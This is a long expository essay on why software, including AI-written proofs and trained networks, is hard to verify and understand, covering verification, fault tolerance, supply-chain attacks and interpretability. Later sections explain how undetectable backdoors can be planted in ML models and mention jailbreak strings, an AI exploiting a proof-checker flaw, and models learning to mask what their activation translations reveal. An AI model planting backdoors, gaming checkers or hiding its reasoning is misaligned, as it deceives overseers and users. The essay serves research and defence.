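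If an AI such as Claude describes a program in a formal language, any proof about that description applies only to the AI's interpretation of the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on the method, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct grammar but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

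Andrews and Zhang guarded against this by testing every Lean copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. Anthropic similarly tested an interpreter it had verified for part of the Python language, running more than 1.7 million random programs and comparing the results with CPython's. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and OpenNET reports that the rest were known borderline cases. Tests like these can't establish that a model is accurate for every input, so the guarantee for every run still depends in part on tests that cover only some inputs.

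### Faults around the proof

Verified code has to run alongside unverified code. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified *distributed systems*, which run on several computers at once. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified parts, for example in code that passed data to the network and relied on the network behaving in a certain way.

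*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar case, in which fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean showed that data could overflow the memory reserved for it. The fault was not in the verified program but in the Lean *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A crash affects users the same way wherever the fault is, but the proof let people looking for bugs rule out the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues likewise narrowed their search by building a tool that tests only the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

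The checker can also be wrong. A *soundness bug* lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false, and de Moura published an account of one in Lean's kernel in August 2026. Kleppmann's claim that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker now looks too confident. A mathematician is unlikely to find such a bug by accident, but an AI system that submits millions of attempts solely to get one accepted might find it.

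People can reduce this risk by checking the same proof with different programs. De Moura says that Lean proofs can be exported to other checkers, two of which have been verified. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs sometimes fail together, so each extra checker adds less confidence than it would if failures were independent. Still, a false proof would pass every checker only if they all shared a flaw that let it through, which is far less likely than a mistake in a specification that only one person has reviewed.

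### A proof that nobody reads

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published an attack on the idea of proving programs correct. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, a process that exposes mistakes. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody would do this for them. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They saw little reason for the programmer to feel reassured.

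They also pointed out that real programs change constantly, and that even a small change might require a completely new proof. A specification for a real system would be about as long and messy as the program itself.

Dijkstra had already dismissed an earlier version of the paper as a "political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". He wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, so that both would stay simple enough to follow. The argument about the pool's lesson groups is a proof in this style. Anyone can read it, and it would hold up under the scrutiny De Millo and colleagues had in mind. But hardly anyone has kept proofs this short for programs the size of an operating system.

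Supporters of proof assistants argue instead that nobody needs to read a proof if many people have examined the small program that checks it. The evidence supports this. Claude's proofs for the libraries are typically 30 times as long as the imaginary one, and nobody will discuss them informally, but there is little reason to doubt their individual steps. CompCert's proofs also held up under years of random testing.

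De Millo and colleagues were much closer to the truth about specifications. Deciding whether a specification captures what people want still takes readers who disagree, try it out and notice what is missing. Keles notes that CompCert and seL4 had such readers, experts who reviewed them at length and built other verified systems on top of them, and both still had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and the number of people able to review specifications has not grown at that rate.

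AI has also made it possible to know that something is true without knowing why. This began with computers in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using calculations too long to check by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians already understood the original proof. Two months later Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted the proof's 17.4 million lines and that nobody can explain why the hypothesis is true.

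Whether an unread proof counts as understanding a program depends on what someone needs to know. An engineer who relies on the libexpat proof can correctly say whether any file under 64 megabytes will crash the verified program. Judged by being right about every run, that engineer does better than most people who have read libexpat's code could. But the engineer can answer only that question. The proof's 600,000 lines would be little help in working out what happens with a larger file, whereas anyone who has followed the argument about the lesson groups can predict what that program will do if someone enters a group size of zero.

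This matters most to the people who maintain a program, because they have to predict the effects of changes before making them. If an AI model can produce a new proof after each change, they can at least find out quickly whether the change broke something in the specification. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, sees the renewed interest in verification partly as a response to AI agents writing programs that people don't fully understand. Proofs can improve that understanding, but only of the properties someone has thought to ask about.

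## Limiting the damage when software does something nobody foresaw

Engineers can try to guard against failures that nobody has thought to describe by arranging a system so that a program does little harm, whatever it does. The pool could connect its fee program to a payment terminal that takes money but never pays it out. A child member who came in the evening would then get in free instead of receiving a euro, even if nobody had noticed the negative fee.

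The manager would still have to understand the terminal and be sure that the pool never needs to give refunds. Methods like this can reduce what people need to understand from a large program to something much smaller.

### Giving each part only the access it needs

*Isolation* means running a program so that it can affect the rest of a system only through a few permitted channels. Operating systems normally give each running program its own memory. If the pool's card printer and fee calculator were separate programs, a very long visitor name couldn't overwrite the price, because the card printer couldn't reach the fee calculator's memory.

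In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program should have only the access its job requires. The card-printing program needs the visitor's name and a connection to the printer. If it has no access to members' bank details, it can't leak them even after an intruder has taken it over, though the intruder could still print a thousand cards.

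Ghormley and colleagues describe an attack that stricter permissions could have limited. In March 2022 the developer of node-ipc, a package that programs use to exchange messages, added code to protest against Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The code replaced the contents of files with a heart symbol on computers in Russia or Belarus. The package had more than four million downloads a month. Such packages usually run with all the permissions of the program that includes them, although passing messages doesn't require access to users' files.

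Many programs need dangerous permissions. A word processor, for example, has to be able to overwrite documents. Isolation also depends on the software that enforces it. The operating system kernel seL4 is small and verified, whereas a flaw anywhere in the far larger Linux kernel might let a program escape. Someone therefore has to understand the enforcing software and what each permission allows, but not everything the isolated program might do.

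### Checks while a program runs

The pool could also add a line that stops the fee program if the price is below zero. This takes one comparison per run, however many discounts there are. A programmer has to know which condition to check and what the program should do when the check fails. Stopping a fee calculator is a nuisance, but Ghormley and colleagues point out that there may be no good response to a fault in a missile already in flight.

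The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, failed because of how its guidance computer responded to a software error. When the processor detected that a number had become too large for the 16 bits reserved for it, the computer shut down, as its specification required. The backup computer ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Ignoring the error would have been harmless, because the calculation that caused it served no purpose after lift-off.

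Another kind of check compares two separately written programs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the control system for the wing flaps and slats, and the crew could land safely without it. Because both systems have a safe fallback, these checks work without revealing which program is right.

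### Twenty-seven versions of one program

With three versions of a program, a majority vote can keep a system running when one is wrong. Engineers call this *N-version programming*. Its benefit depends on how often two versions fail together, which Knight and Leveson measured.

Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an imaginary missile-defence system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Working separately, the students wrote 27 versions, ranging from 327 to 1,004 lines. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 results it produced for each input with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

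Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed. Given each version's failure rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent.

Some programmers made the same mistakes, and about half of all the faults appeared in two or more versions. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The version written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

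The result annoyed supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. They objected that the problem was too small, the tests inadequate and the programming process too casual. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. The method, as Avizienis (1990) describes it in *Software Fault Tolerance*, includes rules for keeping teams apart and measures to make their programs different.

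In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA group had counted similar faults without testing whether failures were independent, even though two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the UCLA programs had less room to differ than the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

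One critic objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions agree on it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the application, since a railway can stop its trains when programs disagree but an aircraft has to keep flying.

Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied 20 programs from four universities. Their team included Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly. According to Knight and Leveson, these programs didn't fail independently either. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

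Voting among versions can make failures rarer, even though the evidence is clearly against assuming that the versions fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only one or two. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer, not the several hundred times expected under independence. Knight and Leveson noted that hardly anyone had checked whether spending the same money on testing or proof would achieve more.

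That comparison may now have a different result. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes them all, they might share even more mistakes than the students' programs did. Adding versions also doesn't help if the specification they share is wrong.

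### A simple program in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a design called *Simplex*, in which the only program people need to understand thoroughly is a simple backup. A complex program controls the system most of the time. A monitor hands control to the backup before the system reaches a situation from which the backup couldn't keep it safe.

Suppose a robot cleans the tiles beside a pool. A complicated program plans its route, and a backup only brakes. Braking reduces the robot's speed by 2 metres per second every second, so from a speed of *v* metres per second it stops within *v*²/4 metres. At 3 metres per second, that is 2.25 metres.

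The monitor has to act a little earlier, because it checks the robot only ten times a second. Suppose the motor can increase the speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. Before the next check, the robot could travel 0.305 metres and reach 3.1 metres per second, and it would then need 2.40 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake if the edge of the pool is less than about 2.71 metres ahead.

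This calculation doesn't depend on how the route planner works, so developers could replace the planner every week without affecting the guarantee. But someone has to understand the monitor, the sensors, the motor and the brakes. If wet tiles make the brakes half as effective, the robot needs 4.5 metres to stop from 3 metres per second and ends up in the water.

One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's. The design suits machines for which engineers can describe mathematically which situations are safe. It is much harder to apply to a payroll system, which has no equivalent of brakes.

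### Releasing an update a little at a time

When nobody can predict how an update will behave everywhere, its makers can send it to a few computers first. The US security company CrowdStrike did not do this on 19 July 2024, when it updated the data that its Falcon software uses to recognise attacks. The new file required Falcon to examine 21 values, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read the missing value from beyond the memory set aside for them.

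Falcon ran inside the Windows kernel, where an error like this stops the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and someone had to repair them by hand. CISA and its partners cite an estimate of $15 billion in losses.

CrowdStrike had tested this feature of Falcon and used it without trouble for months. Earlier files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never had to read it. An automatic checker also approved the faulty file. The company already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, but it sent data files to all customers at once.

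If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a thousand of the computers that crashed, about 8,500 would soon have failed, and the company could have stopped there. Its engineers would have needed a reliable sign that computers were failing, enough time to notice it, and a way to halt the release, but they wouldn't have needed to understand the fault beforehand. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

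Gradual release is much less effective against rare or delayed faults. If a fault affected one computer in 10,000, a first group of 8,500 computers would have a 57 percent chance of including at least one affected computer, and its owner might dismiss the fault as an ordinary crash. Gradual release also leaves some users exposed for longer when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

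### Starting from the accident

Engineers can choose where to put these protections by working backwards from the outcomes they want to prevent. Leveson developed a method for this called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. Analysts list the unacceptable losses, then the conditions, or *hazards*, that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives.

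For every command in the diagram, they consider four ways it could be dangerous:

- A controller doesn't give it when it is needed.
- A controller gives it when it is unsafe.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen, including through a misleading display or a tired operator.

One hazard of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is that its high-power beam can injure a patient if it reaches them without passing through the equipment that normally weakens and spreads it. The command to switch on the beam is therefore unsafe whenever that equipment is out of position. An engineer can use a mechanical or electrical lock to keep the beam off in that situation, without knowing which of the program's paths might give the command.

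The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had hardware interlocks. The makers of its successor, the Therac-25, left them out and relied on software instead. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25 accidents and reported that one of the faults that caused overdoses was also in the Therac-20's software, where it only blew fuses.

The method also covers accidents in which every part works as specified. Investigators concluded that NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs jolted as they unfolded and the software treated the resulting signal as a landing, switching off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

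Analysts still have to know which outcomes matter and every way the software can influence them, because the analysis does nothing to prevent a loss that nobody thought of. They can do this for a radiotherapy machine, but the maker of a general-purpose database can't list the hazards of every hospital and power station that might use it.

### What buyers rely on

Organisations that buy software often can't examine it themselves, so they rely on indirect evidence. One kind is an *attestation*, a supplier's formal assurance about a product, such as that its programmers followed secure practices. An attestation makes it easier to hold the supplier responsible later, but the supplier may be mistaken, or lying, as Volkswagen was.

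The US company SolarWinds makes Orion, a product that manages computer networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence secretly added a *backdoor*, a hidden way in, to an Orion update. Ghormley and colleagues recount that the attackers added it while SolarWinds was turning the source code into a finished program. The source code was therefore clean, and SolarWinds mistakenly added its digital signature to the infected program, which more than 18,000 customers installed. The signature correctly showed that nobody had changed the program since SolarWinds signed it.

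The backdoor in SolarWinds' software lay dormant for 12 to 14 days after installation, long enough to outlast many tests and staged releases. It went undiscovered for about nine months. SolarWinds then searched its other products for similar code and found none, but the search could not rule out a different backdoor.

A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a product. Its value became clear in December 2021, when the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, a widely used component for recording error messages. Attackers could use a specially written message to make a computer download and run their code. About 175,000 applications depended on Log4j indirectly, one of them through 30 levels of other components. A list helps owners quickly check whether they have the faulty component, but it would not have revealed the flaw during the eight years before anyone reported it.

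Monitoring software watches programs as they run and tries to block harmful actions. It can stop attacks that nobody foresaw, but only once they have begun, and the SolarWinds backdoor tried to disable such tools. The monitor is also another program that the buyer has to trust. Falcon, for example, needed deep access to Windows.

CISA and its partners consider these measures useful but insufficient for critical systems. They also encourage customers to buy products that a trusted third party has certified. The certifier has less reason to lie than the supplier, but may have no better way to find out what the software can do.

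### Three options and a national effort

Ghormley and colleagues set out three options that the United States could combine. It could accept the gap, as people accept that cars cause accidents. It could greatly expand its current work, including testing and expert analysis of finished programs. Or it could invest in automated tools for answering questions about everything a program might do.

They favour the tools because accepting the gap becomes riskier as more of society depends on software, and starting late would do harm if the research takes decades. They think more testing would help, and quote Hoare's view that testing works partly by driving error-prone programmers like himself out of the profession. But testing can't keep up with the amount of software or reliably expose hidden attacks. They admit that the tools are the most expensive option and might bring little benefit for years.

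CISA and its partners likewise call for a coordinated national effort, which they compare to the Manhattan Project and the space race. They want the government to change its purchasing rules, remove legal obstacles to analysing software and pay for long-term research. As a guide to the cost, they point to the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $11 billion for research on computer hardware and $39 billion in incentives for factories and equipment.

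### How much the workshop polls can support

The hope that analysis could improve 10 to 100 times comes from the March 2023 workshop. Twenty-nine specialists, each with at least five years' experience of building analysis tools, took part in its technical sessions. In one poll, 23 of them guessed how much the ability to understand software could increase in ten years if all non-technical obstacles disappeared. Five chose a factor of up to 10, 13 chose 10 to 100, and 5 chose more than 100.

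The specialists wrote the questions quickly and voted on them in one afternoon, and the organisers acknowledge that the process "was not scientifically rigorous". They did not invite industry or universities. A bigger problem is that nobody defined what would increase tenfold. It could be the number of programs that analysts can check, the speed of each check or the range of questions they can answer. The specialists also complained that they had no good way to compare existing tools, so they couldn't have measured a tenfold improvement.

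Recent progress nevertheless makes their guess look reasonable for some tasks. Few people in 2023 would have expected anything like Claude's proofs for existing libraries so soon. This progress came mainly from commercial AI models, though only one of the workshop's 14 research priorities was about machine learning.

The claim that too little money caused the gap has weaker support. The agencies give no figures for spending on analysis or on software production. The main evidence is a poll in which 25 of 26 specialists wanted at least ten times more funding for their own field. The agreement between the two reports adds little support, because the agencies cite the Sandia group's work and, according to NIST, one of its authors has advised CISA since 2019.

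The specialists are more convincing about their own working conditions, because here they are describing experience instead of predicting the future. Twenty-five of 27 said they had made bad design choices because they had to deliver quick results. All 27 had waited more than six months for permission to share a tool or result, and 17 were still waiting. Their answers suggest that some improvement would need new rules more than new money.

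### What has happened since

Shortly before the agencies' report, the Sandia group published a research plan, *Software Understanding for National Security (SUNS) Technical Research, Development, and Engineering Roadmap* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2024). In March 2025, specialists from government, industry and universities met at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee to discuss the problem. They were a wider group than the 2023 workshop had included.

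In August 2025 CISA drew attention to the Sandia report. In *Tackling the National Gap in Software Understanding*, Butera and Lai invited experts to help set research priorities and urged manufacturers to design software so that outsiders can analyse the finished product. Such designs could make many later questions easier to answer, but the post includes no funding commitment or requirement for manufacturers to adopt them.

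NASA responded in April 2026 with a notice connecting the agencies' findings to its existing work on checking software for spacecraft and aviation. NASA describes formal methods and other advanced analysis as "essential, not optional", and wants closer examination of software from outside suppliers. The notice includes no new programme, budget or deadline.

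## Why trained networks are harder to understand than written programs

CISA and its partners count AI systems as software, and by the usual measures a language model is rather simple software. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published a C program of about 700 lines that can run Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. The program has few branches, and a test with a single prompt runs nearly all of its lines.

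The difficulty is in a second file, which holds the model's *parameters*, the numbers that the program multiplies and adds to work out which word is likely to come next. The smallest Llama 2 model has almost seven billion of them. A programmer could read the program's 700 lines in an afternoon, but reading the parameters at one per second would take more than 200 years. Even then, the reader would not know what the model does, because a single parameter means very little on its own.

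### A fee calculator that nobody wrote

People choose a model's program, training data and training goal, but they don't choose its parameters, which start out random. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program changes the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. The training program repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They use the term *interpretability gap* for the distance between what models do and what people know about how they do it.

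Naur thought a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, but no team has ever held such a theory of a language model. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

Suppose the pool trained a tiny network on old receipts instead of paying a programmer. The network might end up with two *units*, each of which calculates a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, it could look like this:

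```
a = max(0, 21 - 8*child - 5*member - 7*evening)
b = max(0,  9 - 2*child - 1*member - 4*evening)
fee = a - b
```

These lines give the fees in the original table, including −1 euro for a child member in the evening, but the child discount of 6 euros doesn't appear in them. A reader who looked only at unit `a` might conclude that children get 8 euros off. Here the reader can recover the three discounts by subtracting the second sum from the first, because both sums are positive for every visitor. Subtraction would stop working if a unit output zero for some visitors, and a language model has a great many units that feed into one another.

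Now suppose the receipts happen to include no child member who came in the evening. The network could have a third unit:

```
c = max(0, child + member + evening - 2)
```

This unit outputs zero for every visitor in the receipts, so the network could add any multiple of `c` to the fee and still match every receipt. A child member might pay −1 euro, 5 euros or 5,000 euros in the evening, depending on a number that the receipts do not constrain. In the written program, the lines that produce the other seven fees also determine this eighth one.

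### Counting prompts and patterns

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible prompts of ten tokens, and 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible pages of 500 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and a model may treat many of the sensible ones alike, so the count is an upper limit on how many different things the model does. But attackers can use gibberish too, and in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of apparent nonsense that made several chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse.

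Researchers can also count the patterns of on and off units that occur inside a network. With *n* units, there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns. The pool's three units could have eight, but only two occur, because `a` and `b` are on for everyone and `c` is on only for child members in the evening. While the pattern stays the same, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the number of patterns that occur is a rough measure of how complicated the network's behaviour is.

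Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the patterns of active and inactive units in small networks that they trained to recognise handwritten digits. A network with 60 units has about 10¹⁸ possible patterns, but only about 1,800 occurred across a flat, two-dimensional slice of the possible images. The number that occurred was about half the square of the number of units, and it changed little during training.

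Geometry helps to explain the result. In such a slice, each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 60 straight lines can divide a plane into at most 1,831 pieces. The lines for later layers can bend, which allows vastly more pieces in principle. To create that many, units would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the image changed, which requires either very large parameters or very well-coordinated ones. Hanin and Rolnick found that ordinary training seldom produces such parameters, even in tasks they designed to encourage this.

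Later work mostly agrees. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) adds that, along a straight line through the possible inputs, the average number of pieces grows in proportion to the number of units, however many layers they form. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which a fairly sudden drop in the number of pieces late in training coincided with better resistance to misleading inputs. But the numbers are small because of how people usually train networks. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes a method that doubles the number of patterns with each layer and that greatly reduced errors on simple test problems.

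Hanin and Rolnick's upper limit on the average number of patterns is much less reassuring for whole images than for flat slices. The limit is roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, divided by the factorial of the number of inputs. A small picture of a digit has 784 inputs, so for a network with 10,000 units the limit is more than 10¹²⁰⁵ patterns, compared with 10³⁰¹⁰ if every combination could occur. If a network has fewer units than inputs, the limit is 2ⁿ, where n is the number of units, which is the same as the number of possible combinations. Most current language models also use units that change smoothly instead of switching on and off, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

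### Proving something about a network

Someone who has all of a network's parameters can, in principle, answer any precise question about what it outputs. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that answering such questions is NP-complete for *ReLU* networks, which are built from units like the pool's. Probably no method can always answer them quickly.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take a puzzle with many conditions such as "A or B or C", and ask whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

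max(0, 1 − A − B − C)

outputs 0 if at least one of the three is true and 1 if none is. (For "not A", replace A with 1 − A.) If a network has one such unit per condition and adds up their outputs, the total is zero exactly when every condition holds. A tool that could always quickly work out whether a network's output ever reaches zero could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and these puzzles are themselves NP-complete.

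Like Rice's theorem, the result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools for proving statements about networks. One set of tasks was 100 logic puzzles in network form, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them within a limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle.

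The table shows how the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, did on four other sets of tasks. "Refuted" means the tool found an input that makes the statement false.

| Network | Parameters | Statement to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice is suitable throughout a range of situations | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 418 proved and 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
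| Image recognition with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to the pixels doesn't change the label | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Image recognition with the older VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label | 18 proved, of 18 |

*Reluplex* used the aircraft networks as its test case, and some questions took days to answer while others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions in less than two minutes each.

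The tools did better on a network of 138 million parameters than on a transformer of 76,000, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the small transformer tasks exclude images that a simple method could already handle. Transformers also do more complicated arithmetic, though, and language models are transformers. The smallest Llama 2 model has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in this set of tasks.

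The statements are also narrow. A proof that tiny changes to one photograph don't alter its label doesn't cover any other photograph. The sentence filter is the closest of the four to a language model, but its input is 30 numbers that a separate, larger model produces from each sentence, and the proof doesn't cover that model. In 662 of the tasks, the filter gives the wrong label to some point in the range around a sentence's rewordings, though that point might not correspond to anything a person could write.

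These tools can also make mistakes. In the main part of the contest, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. One of them, Act, reported proofs for all 200 of the small transformer tasks. Nobody could tell from the contest whether all these proofs were correct. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds an input that contradicts it, and the tasks' creators had removed nearly every image for which they could find such an input. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean and Rocq check proofs in ordinary mathematics.

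Even with a much faster tool, developers of language models would still have to work out what to prove. They can define precisely what it means for a label to stay the same, but nobody has written a comparable definition of "never helps anyone build a weapon" that covers every possible conversation.

### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

The contest's tools are meant to find accidental faults. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a network for a customer and deliberately hides a backdoor in it. In the paper's example, a bank pays for a network that decides who gets a loan. The company secretly knows how to get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance by changing the last digits of the requested amount.

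One method uses a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company makes the network check whether the least important digits of the application contain a valid signature. If they do, the network gives whatever answer the company wants. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the altered network treats differently from the original, and cryptographers believe this is practically impossible. The method works with any kind of model, though it is only certain to fool people who can run the network but not inspect it. Someone who could read the whole system might notice the check but still couldn't make it succeed.

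The second method fools inspectors who have every parameter and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network that depend on a large set of random numbers. The dishonest company follows the normal training procedure exactly, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Any efficient test that could tell the altered networks from unaltered ones would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

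Both proofs depend on the assumptions about hard problems, and the second hasn't been extended to large language models trained in the ordinary way. The second proof does show that complete access to a network can be useless for answering one particular question, even when the network has a single layer of units between its inputs and its output. It also limits what anyone can certify. Suppose a training method produced networks that no small change to an input could mislead. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, an inspector couldn't distinguish a robust network from one that a small change can mislead on every input.

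Customers can defend themselves in some ways without finding the backdoor. They could demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure with random numbers it did not choose. They could also add noise to each input to disrupt the exact alterations that a backdoor needs, but this works only if they know roughly how large those alterations can be. Training the network a little further may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build the signature version so that it survives this.

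### From features to circuits

Most networks have not been sabotaged, and researchers can learn a good deal by looking inside them. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a trained network by the computations inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the year before.

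Lindsey and colleagues first needed parts that a person could name. A network's *activations* are the numbers its units output while it processes a text. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, as unit `a` in the pool's network responds to age, membership and time of day. The researchers therefore used the method in *Circuit Tracing* to train a substitute for much of the model. The substitute has 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often give a feature a label, such as "Texas" or "capital city", by reading the texts that activate it.

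Next, the researchers traced how the features affect one another. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude correctly continues with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer, removed the minor ones and grouped the rest. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both methods.

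A graph of the substitute could be wrong about the real model, so the researchers' last step was to intervene in the real one. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had only memorised the sentence would not be expected to respond in this way.

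Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Each graph includes "error" terms for whatever the substitute model fails to reproduce, and doesn't explain how the original model decides which earlier words to use.

A graph explains how the model handled only one prompt. For someone who needs to be right about every run, this is a bigger limitation than the success rate. Similarly, working out why one visitor paid 2 euros is useful if that visitor complains, but it doesn't reveal the lowest possible fee. The researchers suspect that the same mechanisms operate in other prompts, but they can't guarantee it.

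Working out how a trained network operates is also slow. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), people traced the first circuits in the small language model GPT-2 by hand, but newer models have far too many features for that.

### Turning activations into text

Some of the strongest results of 2026 come from methods that translate activations into words, which leaves researchers less to interpret themselves. In May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a system that turns a list of activations into a paragraph of English, then tries to recreate the activations from that paragraph alone. The system can succeed only if the paragraph contains much of the information in the activations.

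*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a test in which AI agents had to find what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could use natural language autoencoders did better than agents that couldn't, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Finding such a fault is closer to a safety inspector's job than explaining how a model names state capitals.

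*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, points out that the translations can be easy to read but contain false claims, and that they depend on which layer of the model the researchers examine. But in some cases, editing a translation and converting it back into activations changed the model's answers, so the text can reflect something the model uses. The commentary recommends treating a recurring theme as a hypothesis to check by other means. It also warns developers against rewarding a model for harmless-looking translations, because the model might then learn to produce them regardless of what else it was doing.

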